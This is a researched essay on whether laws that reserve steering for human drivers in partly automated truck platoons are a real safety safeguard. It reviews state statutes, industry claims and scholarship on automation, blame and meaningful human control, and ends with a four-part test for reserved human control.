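# Is legally reserved human control of one function a real safeguard in partly automated systems?

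## How steering, braking and coordination are divided, and the laws that keep steering human

A truck platoon is a string of trucks that follow one another closely because a radio link coordinates their acceleration and braking. Operators want the short gap because it reduces air resistance and so saves fuel, about 7 per cent for a pair of trucks in track tests. In the simplest kind of platoon, every truck still has a driver who steers. Some American platooning laws are based on this arrangement. They allow the automated system to accelerate, brake and coordinate with the other truck while a person steers. This is reserved control, in which one function is kept for a human while machines handle others. Whether it is a safeguard depends on what the driver of the second truck can see and do.

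### In the following truck

*Driver Assistive Truck Platooning* (Crane, Bridge and Bishop, 2018), a study for Florida's state agencies, describes the first commercial designs. Two trucks travel 40 to 70 feet apart, compared with an average of 170 feet for trucks outside platoons. The driver in front drives normally. The driver behind steers, watches the road and responds to it, while the system controls the accelerator and brakes.

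Engineers call steering lateral control because it keeps or changes the vehicle's sideways position. Longitudinal control means setting the speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead. Monitoring, a separate task, means watching the road and the automation closely enough to notice when action is needed. In the following truck, the machine handles longitudinal control, while the driver handles lateral control and monitoring.

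Adaptive cruise control (ACC), which is older than platooning, uses the vehicle's own sensors to hold a set speed and slow down when needed to keep a chosen gap. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) adds speed and braking data sent by radio from vehicles ahead, and platoons depend on that data.

When the driver of the front truck brakes hard in ordinary traffic, the driver behind has to notice and press the pedal, and then the rear truck's brakes take a moment to engage. A truck with ACC reacts faster, but its radar can't detect the braking until the front truck has begun to slow. With the radio link, the front truck sends its brake command before its own brakes have engaged, and the rear truck brakes at least as hard, almost at once. Peloton Technology, the Silicon Valley company whose system Florida tried out in 2017, said the link cut reaction time from about 1.5 seconds to about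 0.1.

At 65 miles an hour, a truck covers about 95 feet a second. If two trucks brake equally hard to a standstill, the follower needs a gap of about 143 feet to avoid a collision with a braking delay of 1.5 seconds, but less than 10 feet with a delay of 0.1 seconds. Trucks platooning 50 feet apart can therefore brake hard without colliding only when the braking is automated.

Regulators often state the distance as a time gap, the number of seconds a following vehicle needs to reach the point where the vehicle ahead is now. At 65 miles an hour, 40 to 70 feet is roughly 0.4 to 0.7 seconds, and the 170 feet that other trucks keep is about 1.8 seconds. For the European Truck Platooning Challenge, a demonstration drive in 2016, Denmark and Sweden accepted 0.5 seconds, while Belgium required 1.0 to 1.2 seconds.

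The follower's driver does not see the radio messages the trucks exchange. Vehicle-to-vehicle messages carry speed, heading and brake status, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2023). Peloton's system estimated each truck's braking ability, put the truck with the longer stopping distance in front, and set the gap at between 36 and 80 feet. Drivers could not change that gap except by ending the platoon. A remote operations centre gave or withdrew permission to platoon according to the road, weather and traffic. So neither driver controls the coordination. The follower's driver also has a poor view ahead, because at 50 feet the trailer in front blocks most of it. Daimler's developmental system relayed video from the lead truck to a screen in the trucks behind.

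Human drivers in a platoon do more than steer, however. Cars cut in between the trucks, and Crane and colleagues expected the rear driver to spot them early and to end the platoon or brake before the system detects them in the lane. Their safety case relied on this attentiveness, which a law that reserves only steering does not cover.

On the usual scale of driving automation, published by the engineering society SAE International, Level 1 systems automate either steering or speed, and Level 2 systems automate both. A person remains responsible for monitoring at either level. A platoon whose following driver steers is Level 1, so Crane and colleagues concluded that it is fundamentally no different from adaptive cruise control (ACC). That is right as a classification, but it leaves out how much less room the driver has to intervene. A driver with ordinary reactions has just about enough room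 to take over the braking at 170 feet, but not at 50 feet.

Level 2 platoons also existed at the time, so human steering was one design among several. An experimental system in Texas took over the follower's steering once the platoon had formed, and Daimler's system automated both steering and speed.

### Florida's wording

Florida wrote the Level 1 design into law in 2016. Subsection 22 of Florida Statutes' *316.003 Definitions* (2025) still defines "driver-assistive truck platooning technology" as a combination of sensors, vehicle-to-vehicle radio, active safety systems and specialised software used to "link safety systems and synchronize acceleration and braking between two vehicles". The technology therefore handles longitudinal control and coordination for a leader and a single follower. The driver of each truck keeps "steering control and systems command". ACC on its own doesn't meet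 the definition because it has no radio.

Those words leave a power with the driver, who can hold it without using it, and they don't require the driver to watch anything.

The definition does not explain "systems command". It could mean only the ability to switch the system off. Peloton's 2017 operating plan for Michigan supports that reading, because it paired continuous steering control with the driver's "discretion to disengage the System via manual controls". A broader reading would give the driver command of all the truck's systems, including the brakes. That is hard to reconcile with the first half of the definition, which assigns routine braking to the machine, unless "command" means a right to override. A third reading would make the driver answerable for the automation as a whole, much like a ship's master. The first reading is the most workable, though Peloton's plan came after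 the statute and so does not establish what the legislature meant. An off switch helps only if a fault leaves the driver time to use it, and a driver considered "in command" may be blamed even when there was no time to act.

The legislature probably took the division from the industry. In 2015 the Technology and Maintenance Council of the American Trucking Association described platooning in much the same way, with the driver responsible for steering, and Crane and colleagues noted how well the statute matches that description. If so, the clause describes what a product then nearing the market would and would not do, and is weak evidence that anyone judged steering to be the function most worth leaving to a human.

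The last phrase requires compliance with the rules on vehicle-to-vehicle communications set by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator. No such rules existed in 2016. NHTSA proposed a standard in January 2017, but only for new light vehicles, not heavy trucks. It withdrew the proposal on 20 November 2023, according to the Federal Register notice. By then the Federal Communications Commission had opened more than half of the radio band once reserved for traffic safety to unlicensed devices. It had also ordered most of the remaining band to move from the short-range radio that the early platoons used to a newer cellular-based type.

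Florida's transport department ran a platooning pilot with Peloton in late 2017, in which two trucks covered more than 1,000 miles about 65 feet apart. It did so even though the state's definition requires trucks to comply with rules that have not existed so far, and a strict reader could argue that no truck meets it. Crane and colleagues noted that, in practice, trucks could use the radio band for platooning without a federal mandate, under the communications regulator's own rules.

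Florida legislators have tried to replace the definition. The Florida House of Representatives' staff analysis, *CS/HB 1189 Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2018), describes a bill that would have defined a "platoon" as vehicles moving at electronically coordinated speeds, without mentioning steering. The bill passed the House but failed in the Senate, and a similar attempt in 2019 also failed.

### Why platoons needed an exemption

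The main legal obstacle to platooning was the traffic offence of following too closely, not any rule about steering. Florida forbids a truck outside business and residential districts to drive within 300 feet of the vehicle ahead. Michigan and Minnesota set 500 feet for heavy trucks. Other states require a "reasonable and prudent" distance, or enough space for an overtaking vehicle to enter safely. Florida's limit reflects truck brakes and human reaction times, and a 50-foot gap between platooning trucks would violate it. Under a "reasonable and prudent" rule, the legality of the same gap depends on how officials interpret the phrase.

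*Authorizing Automated Vehicle Platooning, 2019 Edition* (2019) gives the fullest count of state exemptions for platoons. It is a guide for legislators from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group that wants every state to exempt platoons. The guide lists 20 states that had done so by mid-2019, with a citation for each, starting with Michigan in 2016. Florida, the state that most explicitly reserves steering for humans, is not on the list because its exemption covered only testing, not ordinary commercial platoons.

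The number of states that permit platoons depends on what one counts as permission. Crane and colleagues counted ten states as of the end of 2017. These included Ohio, where officials interpreted the existing distance rule as permitting platoons, and Arizona, which the Competitive Enterprise Institute does not treat as having an exemption.

Few of the exemptions that the guide quotes reserve any function for a person. The law more often requires a driver to be in the seat than to steer. Georgia's exemption covers vehicles in one lane that use radio to coordinate their movement automatically. Alabama's applies to trailing trucks "engaged in electronic brake coordination". Michigan defines a platoon by its coordinated speeds and separately requires a driver with a commercial licence behind the wheel of each commercial vehicle. The model text that the Competitive Enterprise Institute offers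 to other states would exempt any non-leading vehicle whose speed is automatically coordinated, and does not mention steering or monitoring.

### Minnesota and New York

Minnesota's law comes closer than Florida's to naming what the safety case depends on. Minnesota Statutes' *169.881 Vehicle Platoons* requires a plan that the transport commissioner has approved, valid for at most a year, and limits a platoon to three vehicles. Each vehicle must have a licensed driver in the driver's seat who is "monitoring performance of the vehicle at all times". The definition that the Legislature took up in 2019, which the Competitive Enterprise Institute quotes as enacted, leaves "system monitoring and intervention" to each vehicle's human operator and does not mention steering.

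The state's transport department, MnDOT, assumes that drivers will steer anyway. Its public guide, *Truck Platooning*, lists steering, watching the system and intervening as the driver's tasks. It says that in a malfunction the driver will take control and react as drivers do without the system today. The braking calculations make that expectation doubtful for a truck 50 feet behind another. MnDOT's *Standard terms and requirements* require each driver to comply with all traffic laws, and after a collision the drivers or owners must report whether the platooning system was engaged.

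A following truck that steers itself while a licensed person watches from the driver's seat fails Florida's definition, because the driver no longer controls the steering, but it could arguably satisfy Minnesota's. A driver who steers competently but ignores the automation meets Florida's definition and breaks Minnesota's rule. Minnesota's condition is closer to what matters for safety but much harder to enforce, because a police officer can see whether someone is in the seat but not whether that person is monitoring.

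New York Vehicle and Traffic Law's *Control of steering mechanism* (2014) prohibits anyone from operating a moving motor vehicle without at least one hand, or a prosthetic device, on the steering mechanism. The rule does not concern platoons, and New York is not among the 20 exempting states. The legislature had last amended the section in 1971, according to the text of New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7879* (2016), which proposed changing it. A bill in the New York State Assembly (2017) would have repealed it. The rule has outlasted both bills. Compliance is easy to check from outside a car, but the rule requires only contact with the steering mechanism, so a driver whose car steers itself can comply by resting a hand on the wheel without controlling it.

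### Platooning in 2026

The platoons that operators publicised in 2026 no longer rely on a driver to steer the following truck. In June, the defence company Kratos (2026) announced that a two-truck platoon had carried racing equipment from Charlotte, North Carolina, to a naval base in California. A person drove the lead truck, and the second truck steered, braked and set its speed automatically while a safety rider on board supervised. Truck News' *Kratos completes cross-country autonomous platooning deployment* reports that the company has also worked with Ohio and Indiana on a pilot along Interstate 70.

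The other live project hauls sugar beet for Minn-Dak Farmers Cooperative, which processes it at Wahpeton, North Dakota, close to the Minnesota border. Oscarson (2024) described a plan for one lead truck and one follower, at least 150 feet apart, for use when the cooperative could not find qualified drivers. That spacing is more than twice what the fuel-saving designs used, and the cooperative's aim is to save labour. Metzger, in *Autonomous Sugarbeet Hauling*, a presentation to Minnesota legislators, described a human-driven lead truck with a "driverless follower" and more than 100,000 miles of experience. He proposed that in Minnesota a safety rider with a commercial licence sit behind the follower's wheel at all times.

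Minnesota's 2019 platooning law remains open to applicants but could not accommodate the project, apparently because the law covers only controlled-access trunk highways and beet trucks use county roads, as Burress (2026) explains in *Vehicle platooning pilot project*, a summary for the state House. The Minnesota Legislature's *HF 3553* (2026) would open named local routes until 2030 and still require a certificate that each human driver holds the right licence. According to RRFN's *Minn-Dak autonomous truck project gets hearing in St Paul* (2026), the project had run for two years in North Dakota by March, and a Minnesota House committee heard the bill and laid it over for later consideration.

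Meanwhile, much of the industry has moved to trucks that need neither a lead truck nor a driver. Truck News' *Kodiak doubles driverless fleet, unveils triple-trailer capability* reports that Kodiak, an autonomous-truck developer, had 20 fully driverless trucks at work early in the year. Kodiak plans to remove the safety observer from its trucks on the Dallas–Houston highway route by the end of 2026, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). FreightWaves' *Volvo Autonomous Solutions to remove safety drivers in Q1 2027* reports that Volvo intends to remove safety drivers from its trucks in the first quarter of 2027. In Florida, the 2016 act that ordered the state's platooning study also dropped the requirement for a driver to be present in an autonomous vehicle.

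Reserved steering has a short history in truck platoons and a much longer one in ordinary traffic. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) was already in hundreds of thousands of cars and trucks by 2018. When a driver uses it without automated steering, ACC controls the gap to the vehicle ahead while the driver steers, and the gap is usually larger than in a platoon.

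## The case that human steering is a real safeguard

In July 2016 Missouri's governor, Jay Nixon, vetoed a bill that would have allowed platooning tests with pairs of linked trucks on the state's roads. Two months earlier a Tesla on Autopilot had run under a semi-trailer, killing the Tesla's driver. Nixon cited that crash and wrote that the long-term safety of automated driving "remains unproven", according to Transport Topics' *Missouri Governor Vetoes Pilot Truck Platooning Program*.

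Richard Bishop, a consultant to developers of truck technology who later co-wrote the Florida study, answered that Nixon had confused two systems. In an email quoted in Heavy Duty Trucking's *Veto of Truck Platooning Bill a Mistake, Says Industry Consultant* (2016), he wrote that a first-generation platooning system "only controls the pedals". The two drivers still steer and watch the road, whereas Autopilot also steers and so allows its driver to stop driving. He compared platooning to driving with adaptive cruise control (ACC), as the Florida study did.

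Legislators, developers and transport officials have defended human steering on four grounds. These depend on different facts, so one can fail while another holds.

### Steering keeps a driver's eyes on the road

A typical American highway lane is 12 feet wide and a truck is 8.5 feet wide, which leaves less than two feet on each side. At 65 miles an hour, a truck pointed one degree off course moves sideways about 1.7 feet a second, so it starts to leave its lane after about one second. A driver who has to keep correcting the steering can't read or doze for long, and will usually see the truck ahead while watching the lane. FleetOwner's *One driver two trucks paving the way to public automation acceptance* quotes Steve Boyd, Peloton's co-founder and later its chief executive, describing the drivers in both trucks as "fully engaged and steering at all times".

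Steering protects people in this way only if it makes drivers look at the things the automation may get wrong, and keeps them looking for hours. A driver can stay in lane by watching the painted lines and the trailer doors in front, and still miss a car that is about to cut in. Eye-tracking or reaction-time tests could refute the argument by showing that drivers who only steer notice hazards too late to act.

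In 2018 the supporting evidence came mostly from drivers' own accounts. Crane and colleagues describe interviews with four test drivers, all employed by a platooning developer. The drivers insisted that they did not feel disengaged in the following truck, and one said a day there was no more tiring than a day of driving alone. In COMPANION, a European project, questionnaires showed higher awareness among drivers of following trucks than among lead drivers. The researchers attributed this to the information on the following drivers' screens, so the result is better evidence that the display keeps drivers aware than that steering does. Many fleet managers, however, expected drivers to be too distracted or bored to react quickly.

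### The driver can override the machine

Mike Rohrkaste, a Wisconsin legislator, assured colleagues that platooning drivers would keep "ultimate control over their individual vehicles, including steering", according to Land Line's *Four more states adopt rule changes to accommodate truck platoons* (2018). When Louisiana legislators asked what would happen if a vehicle merged into a platoon, their colleague Kenny Havard replied that tapping the brake disengages the system, much as it does cruise control.

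When a driver ended a Peloton platoon, the rear driver took over the pedals only after the system had widened the gap enough for manual driving, according to *Peloton's 9 Safety Principles for Truck Platooning* (Lockridge, 2019).

Cut-ins, when another vehicle enters the gap between platooning trucks, are the best evidence for this argument. During Florida's pilot, the rear driver saw a few coming and braked manually, and the system never had to start hard braking. In the European Truck Platooning Challenge, drivers separated their trucks at junctions, at ramps and in dense traffic, even where the organisers did not require it. Drivers also get regular practice with cut-ins. Boyd reported one every 620 miles across seven customer fleets. Some customers' trucks platooned more than 700 miles in a day, according to Peloton Technology, so a busy pair of trucks could expect about one cut-in daily.

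A driver needs time and room to override the automation. A cut-in usually develops in plain view over a few seconds, but if the automated brakes fail 50 feet behind a truck that is braking hard, the driver has very little of either. One of the four test drivers recalled that in early hard-braking trials he held his foot over the brake pedal, and the truck always braked before his foot reached it. He meant this as praise, but it also suggests that he would have braked late if the system had failed. He could have swerved instead, but only if the next lane or the shoulder was empty, he could see past the trailer to confirm this, and a loaded truck would stay upright.

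Opponents of a 2017 Missouri bill warned that with less space between trucks, a mechanical failure could cause a crash, according to the Missouri House of Representatives' *HCS HB 108* summary. Researchers could test whether drivers can prevent such a crash by making the automated braking fail without warning in track or simulator trials. If alert drivers still hit the truck ahead, the power to override does not protect against that failure, though it may still help when another vehicle cuts in.

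### One licensed person answers for the truck

Crane and colleagues argued that questions of liability stay much as they are in ordinary driving when each truck has an engaged driver. Texas took a similar approach in 2017. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis C.S.H.B. 1791* describes a bill under which an operator may be "assisted" by connected brakes in keeping the legally required distance, so the duty stays with the operator. Ted Scott, then director of engineering services at the American Trucking Associations, expected this clarity to disappear once trucks could also hold their lane. "Is a driver still a driver when that happens?" he asked in Transport Topics' *States Passing Legislation to Clear Way for Platooning Tests*.

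A driver who could lose their licence has a reason to refuse to platoon in fog, and an injured motorist knows whom to hold responsible. But holding drivers responsible prevents crashes only if the prospect of blame changes what they do, and if what they do can change the outcome. Blaming a driver for a brake fault that nobody could have corrected in time deters no one, and it may weaken the developer's incentive to prevent the fault. Opponents of Missouri's 2018 bill wanted both the software provider and the trucking company to carry insurance, according to the Missouri House of Representatives' *HCS HB 1295* summary. Court and insurance records could show whether drivers regularly pay for failures they had no time to correct. If so, the rule would be allocating blame without making anyone safer.

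A state can also make someone answerable without reserving steering for a human. Land Line's *States move to slam brakes on self-driving trucks* reports that Colorado legislators sent their governor a bill in 2026 that would require a licensed driver in a heavy autonomous truck to monitor the system and step in to stop unsafe driving. Fines would start at $1,000.

### Machines brake and people anticipate

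In *Platooning and Automated Work Zone Vehicles Legislation*, Basinger (2018) told Pennsylvania senators on behalf of the state police that simultaneous braking "virtually eliminates reaction time". At the same hearing, Boyd (2018) said that Peloton's system still relied on drivers to steer, observe and intervene.

Peloton relied on its drivers to anticipate cut-ins, and the system would open the gap if they missed one. This is the most persuasive of the four arguments because it does not require drivers to brake faster than a machine.

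The case for human steering as a safeguard depends on drivers anticipating hazards as well when the system controls the pedals as when they do. Trials in which drivers spotted cut-ins later when the system controlled the pedals would count heavily against it, as would crashes in which the driver left the system to handle a hazard it failed to detect.

The argument is also a weak reason to reserve steering in particular, since a person can watch for cut-ins while a machine steers. Gex Williams, a Kentucky senator who supports driverless trucks, said that automated vehicles don't get tired, drunk or distracted (quoted in Repairer Driven News, *Kentucky legislators override governor veto; pass autonomous vehicle law*, 2024). If each task should go to whoever does it better, people should steer only until machines can steer better.

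### Safer than manual driving, or safer because a person steers?

Supporters tend to conflate two claims. The first is that a platoon with human steering is safer than the same trucks driven manually. The second is that the platoon is safe because a human steers.

In reply to Nixon, Bishop argued that trucks equipped for platooning would probably be safer than most others even when not platooning, because the technology builds on collision-mitigation systems. He may well be right. Crane and colleagues cite the carrier Conway, which had 71 per cent fewer rear-end collisions with such systems on 12,600 tractors. Well under a tenth of American trucks had both collision mitigation and disc brakes at the time, so a platooning fleet could beat the national average on equipment alone, which would not show that human steering made it safer.

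Josh Switkes, Peloton's other co-founder and its chief executive in 2019, recognised part of the problem and proposed a stricter test. He wanted to compare the same truck, on the same road and with the same safety equipment, before and after the driver switches platooning on: "you're safer after you push that button than you were before". This comparison could isolate the effect of platooning but not that of human steering, because the driver steers both before and after pushing the button.

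Suppose well-equipped trucks driven manually crash ten times over some large distance, and platoons with human steering crash six times over the same distance. The first claim is then true. If platoons whose following trucks steer themselves also crash six times, human steering adds no safety and the second claim is false. If they crash nine times, human steering accounts for three of the four crashes avoided. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing platoons in which humans do different shares of the driving.

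Human steering is a safeguard only if it catches what other parts of the system get wrong. A Level 1 truck would leave the road without its driver, but this shows only that the truck needs someone to steer it, just as it needs tyres. An alert driver may catch an error when a car cuts in, but be no help when a braking command fails.

Developers have not treated the follower's driver as essential. Peloton announced a second product in which a human-driven lead truck guides the steering, acceleration and braking of a driverless follower by radio. Boyd promoted it in the same talk in which he praised drivers for steering at all times. He said fleets needed "a human in the loop", but in the new product that human drives the lead truck. Murphy (2022), in *Neutral Statement on SB 546*, told Kansas legislators that another developer, Locomation, had one driver lead while a second rested in the truck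 behind. A company can consistently hold that one product needs a driver to steer the follower and that extra automation replaces that driver in the next, but not if it also claims that the follower's driver is what makes platooning safe in general.

Kentucky has done the same in law. Its 2018 statute required a licensed driver behind the wheel of each truck in a platoon. The Kentucky Legislature's later version, which took effect on 1 August 2026, requires one only in the lead truck. A bill introduced this year would again require a licensed driver in every truck, according to Land Line's *Self-driving trucks roll back into statehouse fights*.

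### What supporters concede

Few supporters have argued that a steering driver makes close following safe everywhere. Mississippi's 2018 bill limited platoons to two trucks and to divided highways with several lanes, and a Louisiana committee excluded two-lane roads. Basinger accepted the case for faster braking but worried about Pennsylvania's steep grades and winding roads, and about three linked trucks at a merge. Peloton ruled out construction zones, and its system automatically ended a platoon when wiper use suggested rain.

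Missouri's transport department asked only for a trial. *Missouri Efforts to Implement Vehicle Platooning* (Cauwenbergh, 2019) quotes the department's draft of the bill that Nixon vetoed. The draft limited tests to pairs of trucks, required the state highways commission to approve the technology first, and ended the programme after six years. The quoted wording does not mention steering, so Bishop was defending a feature of the product rather than a condition in that draft.

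Crane and colleagues, who support human steering as a safeguard, held that only the system's developer can determine a safe following distance, because that distance depends on the sensors and the radio link. This may concede more than they intended, since it is hard to reconcile with the promise that drivers keep ultimate control.

Some supporters of requiring a person on board describe the requirement as temporary. Kentucky's governor, Andy Beshear, defended it in his 2024 veto as part of an extensive testing period, according to Land Line's *Autonomous trucks are a trending topic at statehouses* (2024). In the Indiana House Republicans' *Ledbetter authors bill to protect Hoosier motorists, slow pursuit of driverless trucks*, Representative Cindy Ledbetter called human backup "an added layer of protection" for now. Ted Eischeid, an Alaska legislator, argued this year that a real driver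 in a massive truck gives people peace of mind, though that could be true even if the driver couldn't prevent anything.

In 2019 Peloton was still studying driver attention, and Switkes acknowledged that trucks had not yet platooned enough miles to prove a safety benefit. The company later reported a perfect safety record with its first six customers. But it allowed platooning only on controlled-access highways in good weather, where a driver has fewer failures to catch, so the record is weak evidence that the drivers kept those trucks safe.

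## The case that the human's control is only nominal

Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* how a person can sit beside an automated process and control very little of it. Writing mainly about industrial plants, she argued that designers tend to think of the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, and also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

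Taking over is harder than doing the whole job by hand. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent months watching may have become a novice by the time something goes wrong and the work calls for more skill than usual. The operator also lacks a feel for the current state of the process. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop one, but a person who must act at once doesn't have that time.

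Watching is no easier, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, drivers can follow New York's rule about keeping a hand on the wheel without paying attention. And if engineers installed a computer because it decides faster and uses more information than a person can, that person can't check its decisions as it makes them, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

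Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to a driver who steers, because that driver still does some of the work. She remarked in passing that operators notice odd behaviour in the variables they look at to control the process, but may miss changes in the others. A driver who steers will notice a crosswind or a soft tyre because both pull at the wheel, but weakening brakes may give no such sign. She also warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If a following truck's brakes fade on a long descent, the system could apply them harder to hold the gap, and the driver might notice nothing until there was little braking left.

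Bainbridge argued that failures that develop within seconds and without warning need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. A platoon of vehicles 50 feet apart faces this kind of failure, because at highway speed the gap allows a braking delay of only about half a second. By her standard, a second automatic system has to protect against a braking fault, whether or not a human is steering.

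### Blame without control

When an automated system fails, people often blame the nearest operator. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator protects the technology by absorbing the blame for a system they had little control over.

Elish compared what the operators knew and could do in three cases. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps because they believed there was too much water. They knew that something was wrong but lacked the information and authority to fix it.

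The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people, had more information. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot had disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. But the stall warning stopped when the nose was dangerously high and sounded again whenever a pilot correctly began to lower it. Technicians using the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, could tell that it had delivered an overdose only when patients reported pain.

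In the first two cases, the press focused on human error. In the Therac-25 case it blamed the computer, which Elish thinks was partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had assigned fault to the manufacturer. She expects operators to be blamed most often just after a widely reported accident, as the safety driver was after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

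American aviation rules make the pilot in command the final authority over the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does. Florida's phrase "systems command" could come to have the same effect for truck drivers. But Elish studied public blame, mostly in the American press, and did not set out to show how courts divide liability or how often operators take the blame unfairly. She also accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse.

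Laws can set up this shift of blame in advance. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies, many of them for software that advises officials such as judges and child-welfare workers. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that most of the evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies expect of them. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges do overrule risk scores, but doing so typically makes their decisions worse.

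Green concluded that policies requiring human oversight create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors shift blame to front-line staff. When Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, although the chief had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

Green writes that oversight rules allow vendors "to have it both ways" by promoting the machine as better than people and then pointing to a person as the safeguard. Similarly, platoon developers offered the driver as the backup for a system that was worth having because a radio link reacts much faster than a driver.

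Green's other charge, that requiring a human makes doubtful systems acceptable, is harder to support for platoons. If legislators had accepted platoons because a human steers, more of the state exemptions would require human steering. Green's evidence also comes mostly from people who assess a machine's advice, whereas a truck driver in a platoon gets no advice and sees only whether the truck brakes.

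### Tracking and tracing

Whether a driver's control is only nominal depends on what counts as real control. The most developed account of real control grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and governments demanded "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed a definition intended to cover vehicles as well.

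They argue that being present, or "in the loop", is not enough, because a person may be able to influence some parts of a system but have no influence over others that matter more morally. This fairly describes a system in which the law reserves steering for a human but the danger lies in the automated braking.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt their definition from a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it is their own and responds to reasons. A man with a severe fear of open spaces may see good reason to go out and help someone in the street but be unable to. His decision-making does not respond well enough to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the process to include the machines through which people act, and arrive at two conditions.

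The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts, so that its behaviour would change if they changed. A system can perform well and still track the wrong thing. One image classifier successfully told wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves in its training pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

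The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that its commanders answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. No single person then meets both requirements, so nobody has meaningful control.

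Neither condition includes touching the controls. *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2018) points out that the theory is therefore both stricter and more lenient than the everyday idea of control. A driver with both hands on the wheel may lack meaningful control because they don't understand how the vehicle works, while someone who only supervises, or does not even supervise, may have it.

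### Steering while the radio brakes

Consider the arrangement in Florida's definition, in which the rear truck brakes on a radio message while its driver steers.

On tracking, the truck's behaviour normally fits the rear driver's most urgent reason for braking, which is to avoid hitting the trailer ahead. If the lead truck had not braked, it would have sent no brake command, and the rear truck would have kept its speed. But the early braking depends on the message, just as the classifier's answer depended on the snow. If the message is lost or false, it no longer matches what the lead truck is doing, and the system has to fall back on its slower radar.

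The driver may want a longer gap for other reasons, such as feeling the load shift. Steering can't lengthen the gap, so under Peloton's rules they would have to end the platoon.

The braking could still meet the tracking condition, because the relevant reasons need not be the rear driver's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also count the reasons of designers and lawmakers, and in a platoon the lead driver's reasons are obvious candidates. The rear truck's braking closely follows the lead driver's decisions and the developer's rules. But if that is what puts the braking under human control, the rear driver's steering contributes nothing to that control.

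On tracing, the rear driver surely knows that others will hold them responsible for a crash. But they may not understand the system, because they see neither the radio messages nor the estimates of braking ability that it uses to set the following distance. The developer's engineers understand both, but may assume that the driver is responsible for the result. That would repeat the gap between programmers and commanders. Training drivers better could close this gap, as could making an engineer or manager at the developer accountable, and neither remedy depends on who steers.

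A person can also be responsible because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is responsible for having driven drunk. Similarly, operators have a duty to check a system before they rely on it, and designers have a duty to make such checks possible. A driver who noticed soft brakes at the depot and joined a platoon anyway would be responsible for the collision, even if they could not prevent it at the last moment. If the fault lay in software that the driver could not inspect, the people who designed or approved the software would be responsible instead.

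In a later paper, *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons* (2021), Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues considered drivers of following vehicles who steer while the system controls speed. They argue that when the gap between vehicles is shorter than a second, the automated system and the lead driver have control in an emergency. They also object to simply naming someone as liable ("nominal liability") when that person has an obvious gap in control.

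However, an imaginary crash in the same paper supports the case for human steering. Three trucks approach roadworks that close their lane. The lead driver expects the automation to change lanes, starts to doubt it, and swerves out at the last moment. The second truck can't copy such a sharp swerve automatically, so it hands control to its driver, who has 1.5 seconds and about 30 metres to react. The second truck runs into the roadworks, and the third follows it.

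Calvert and colleagues conclude that no one had meaningful control at that point. The lead driver had misunderstood the system, the following drivers could not act in time, and the designers had not built it for this situation. But the following trucks were keeping their lane automatically, and their drivers had already seen the roadworks. If those drivers had been steering, they would probably have planned to move over well before the lead truck swerved. Reserving steering for the driver therefore looks like a real safeguard against this particular failure.

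Researchers have begun to test meaningful control with drivers as well as through hypothetical cases. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a simulator experiment in which the car fully controls its speed and partly controls its steering, a division of labour close to a platoon's. Participants overtake on a two-way road in dangerous situations, under two modes of control. The researchers compare objective measurements with the drivers' sense of control. Research on platooning needs the same comparison to supplement drivers' own accounts.

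### A four-part test

The critics' arguments can be combined into a practical test for any function that a law reserves for a person. The test is a synthesis, and none of these authors states it in this form. A reserved control protects against a particular failure only if the person meets all four conditions:

1. **Knowledge.** The person must know that something has failed or is about to. The Therac-25 technicians did not.
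2. **Time.** The person must have long enough to act. Bainbridge thought that no operator could deal with a failure that develops within seconds and without warning.
3. **A control that works.** The person must be able to correct this failure with the controls they have, not just influence some other part of the system.
4. **Authority.** The person must be free to use that control. If an employer penalises drivers for ending platoons, they have less authority than the statute suggests.

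The test is narrower than the theory of meaningful human control, which can be satisfied by a designer hundreds of miles away. It covers only what the person on the spot can prevent, and it has to be run separately for each failure. For a driver steering 50 feet behind another truck, under rules like Peloton's, the results might look like this:

| Failure | Knowledge | Time | A control that works | Authority |
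|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truck drifts out of its lane | Yes | Usually | Steering | Yes |
| A car cuts in | Yes, if the driver sees it coming | Usually a few seconds | Brake pedal | Yes |
| The truck fails to brake when the lead truck brakes hard | Late | Hardly any | Brake pedal, if the brakes work; steering, if there is room | Yes |
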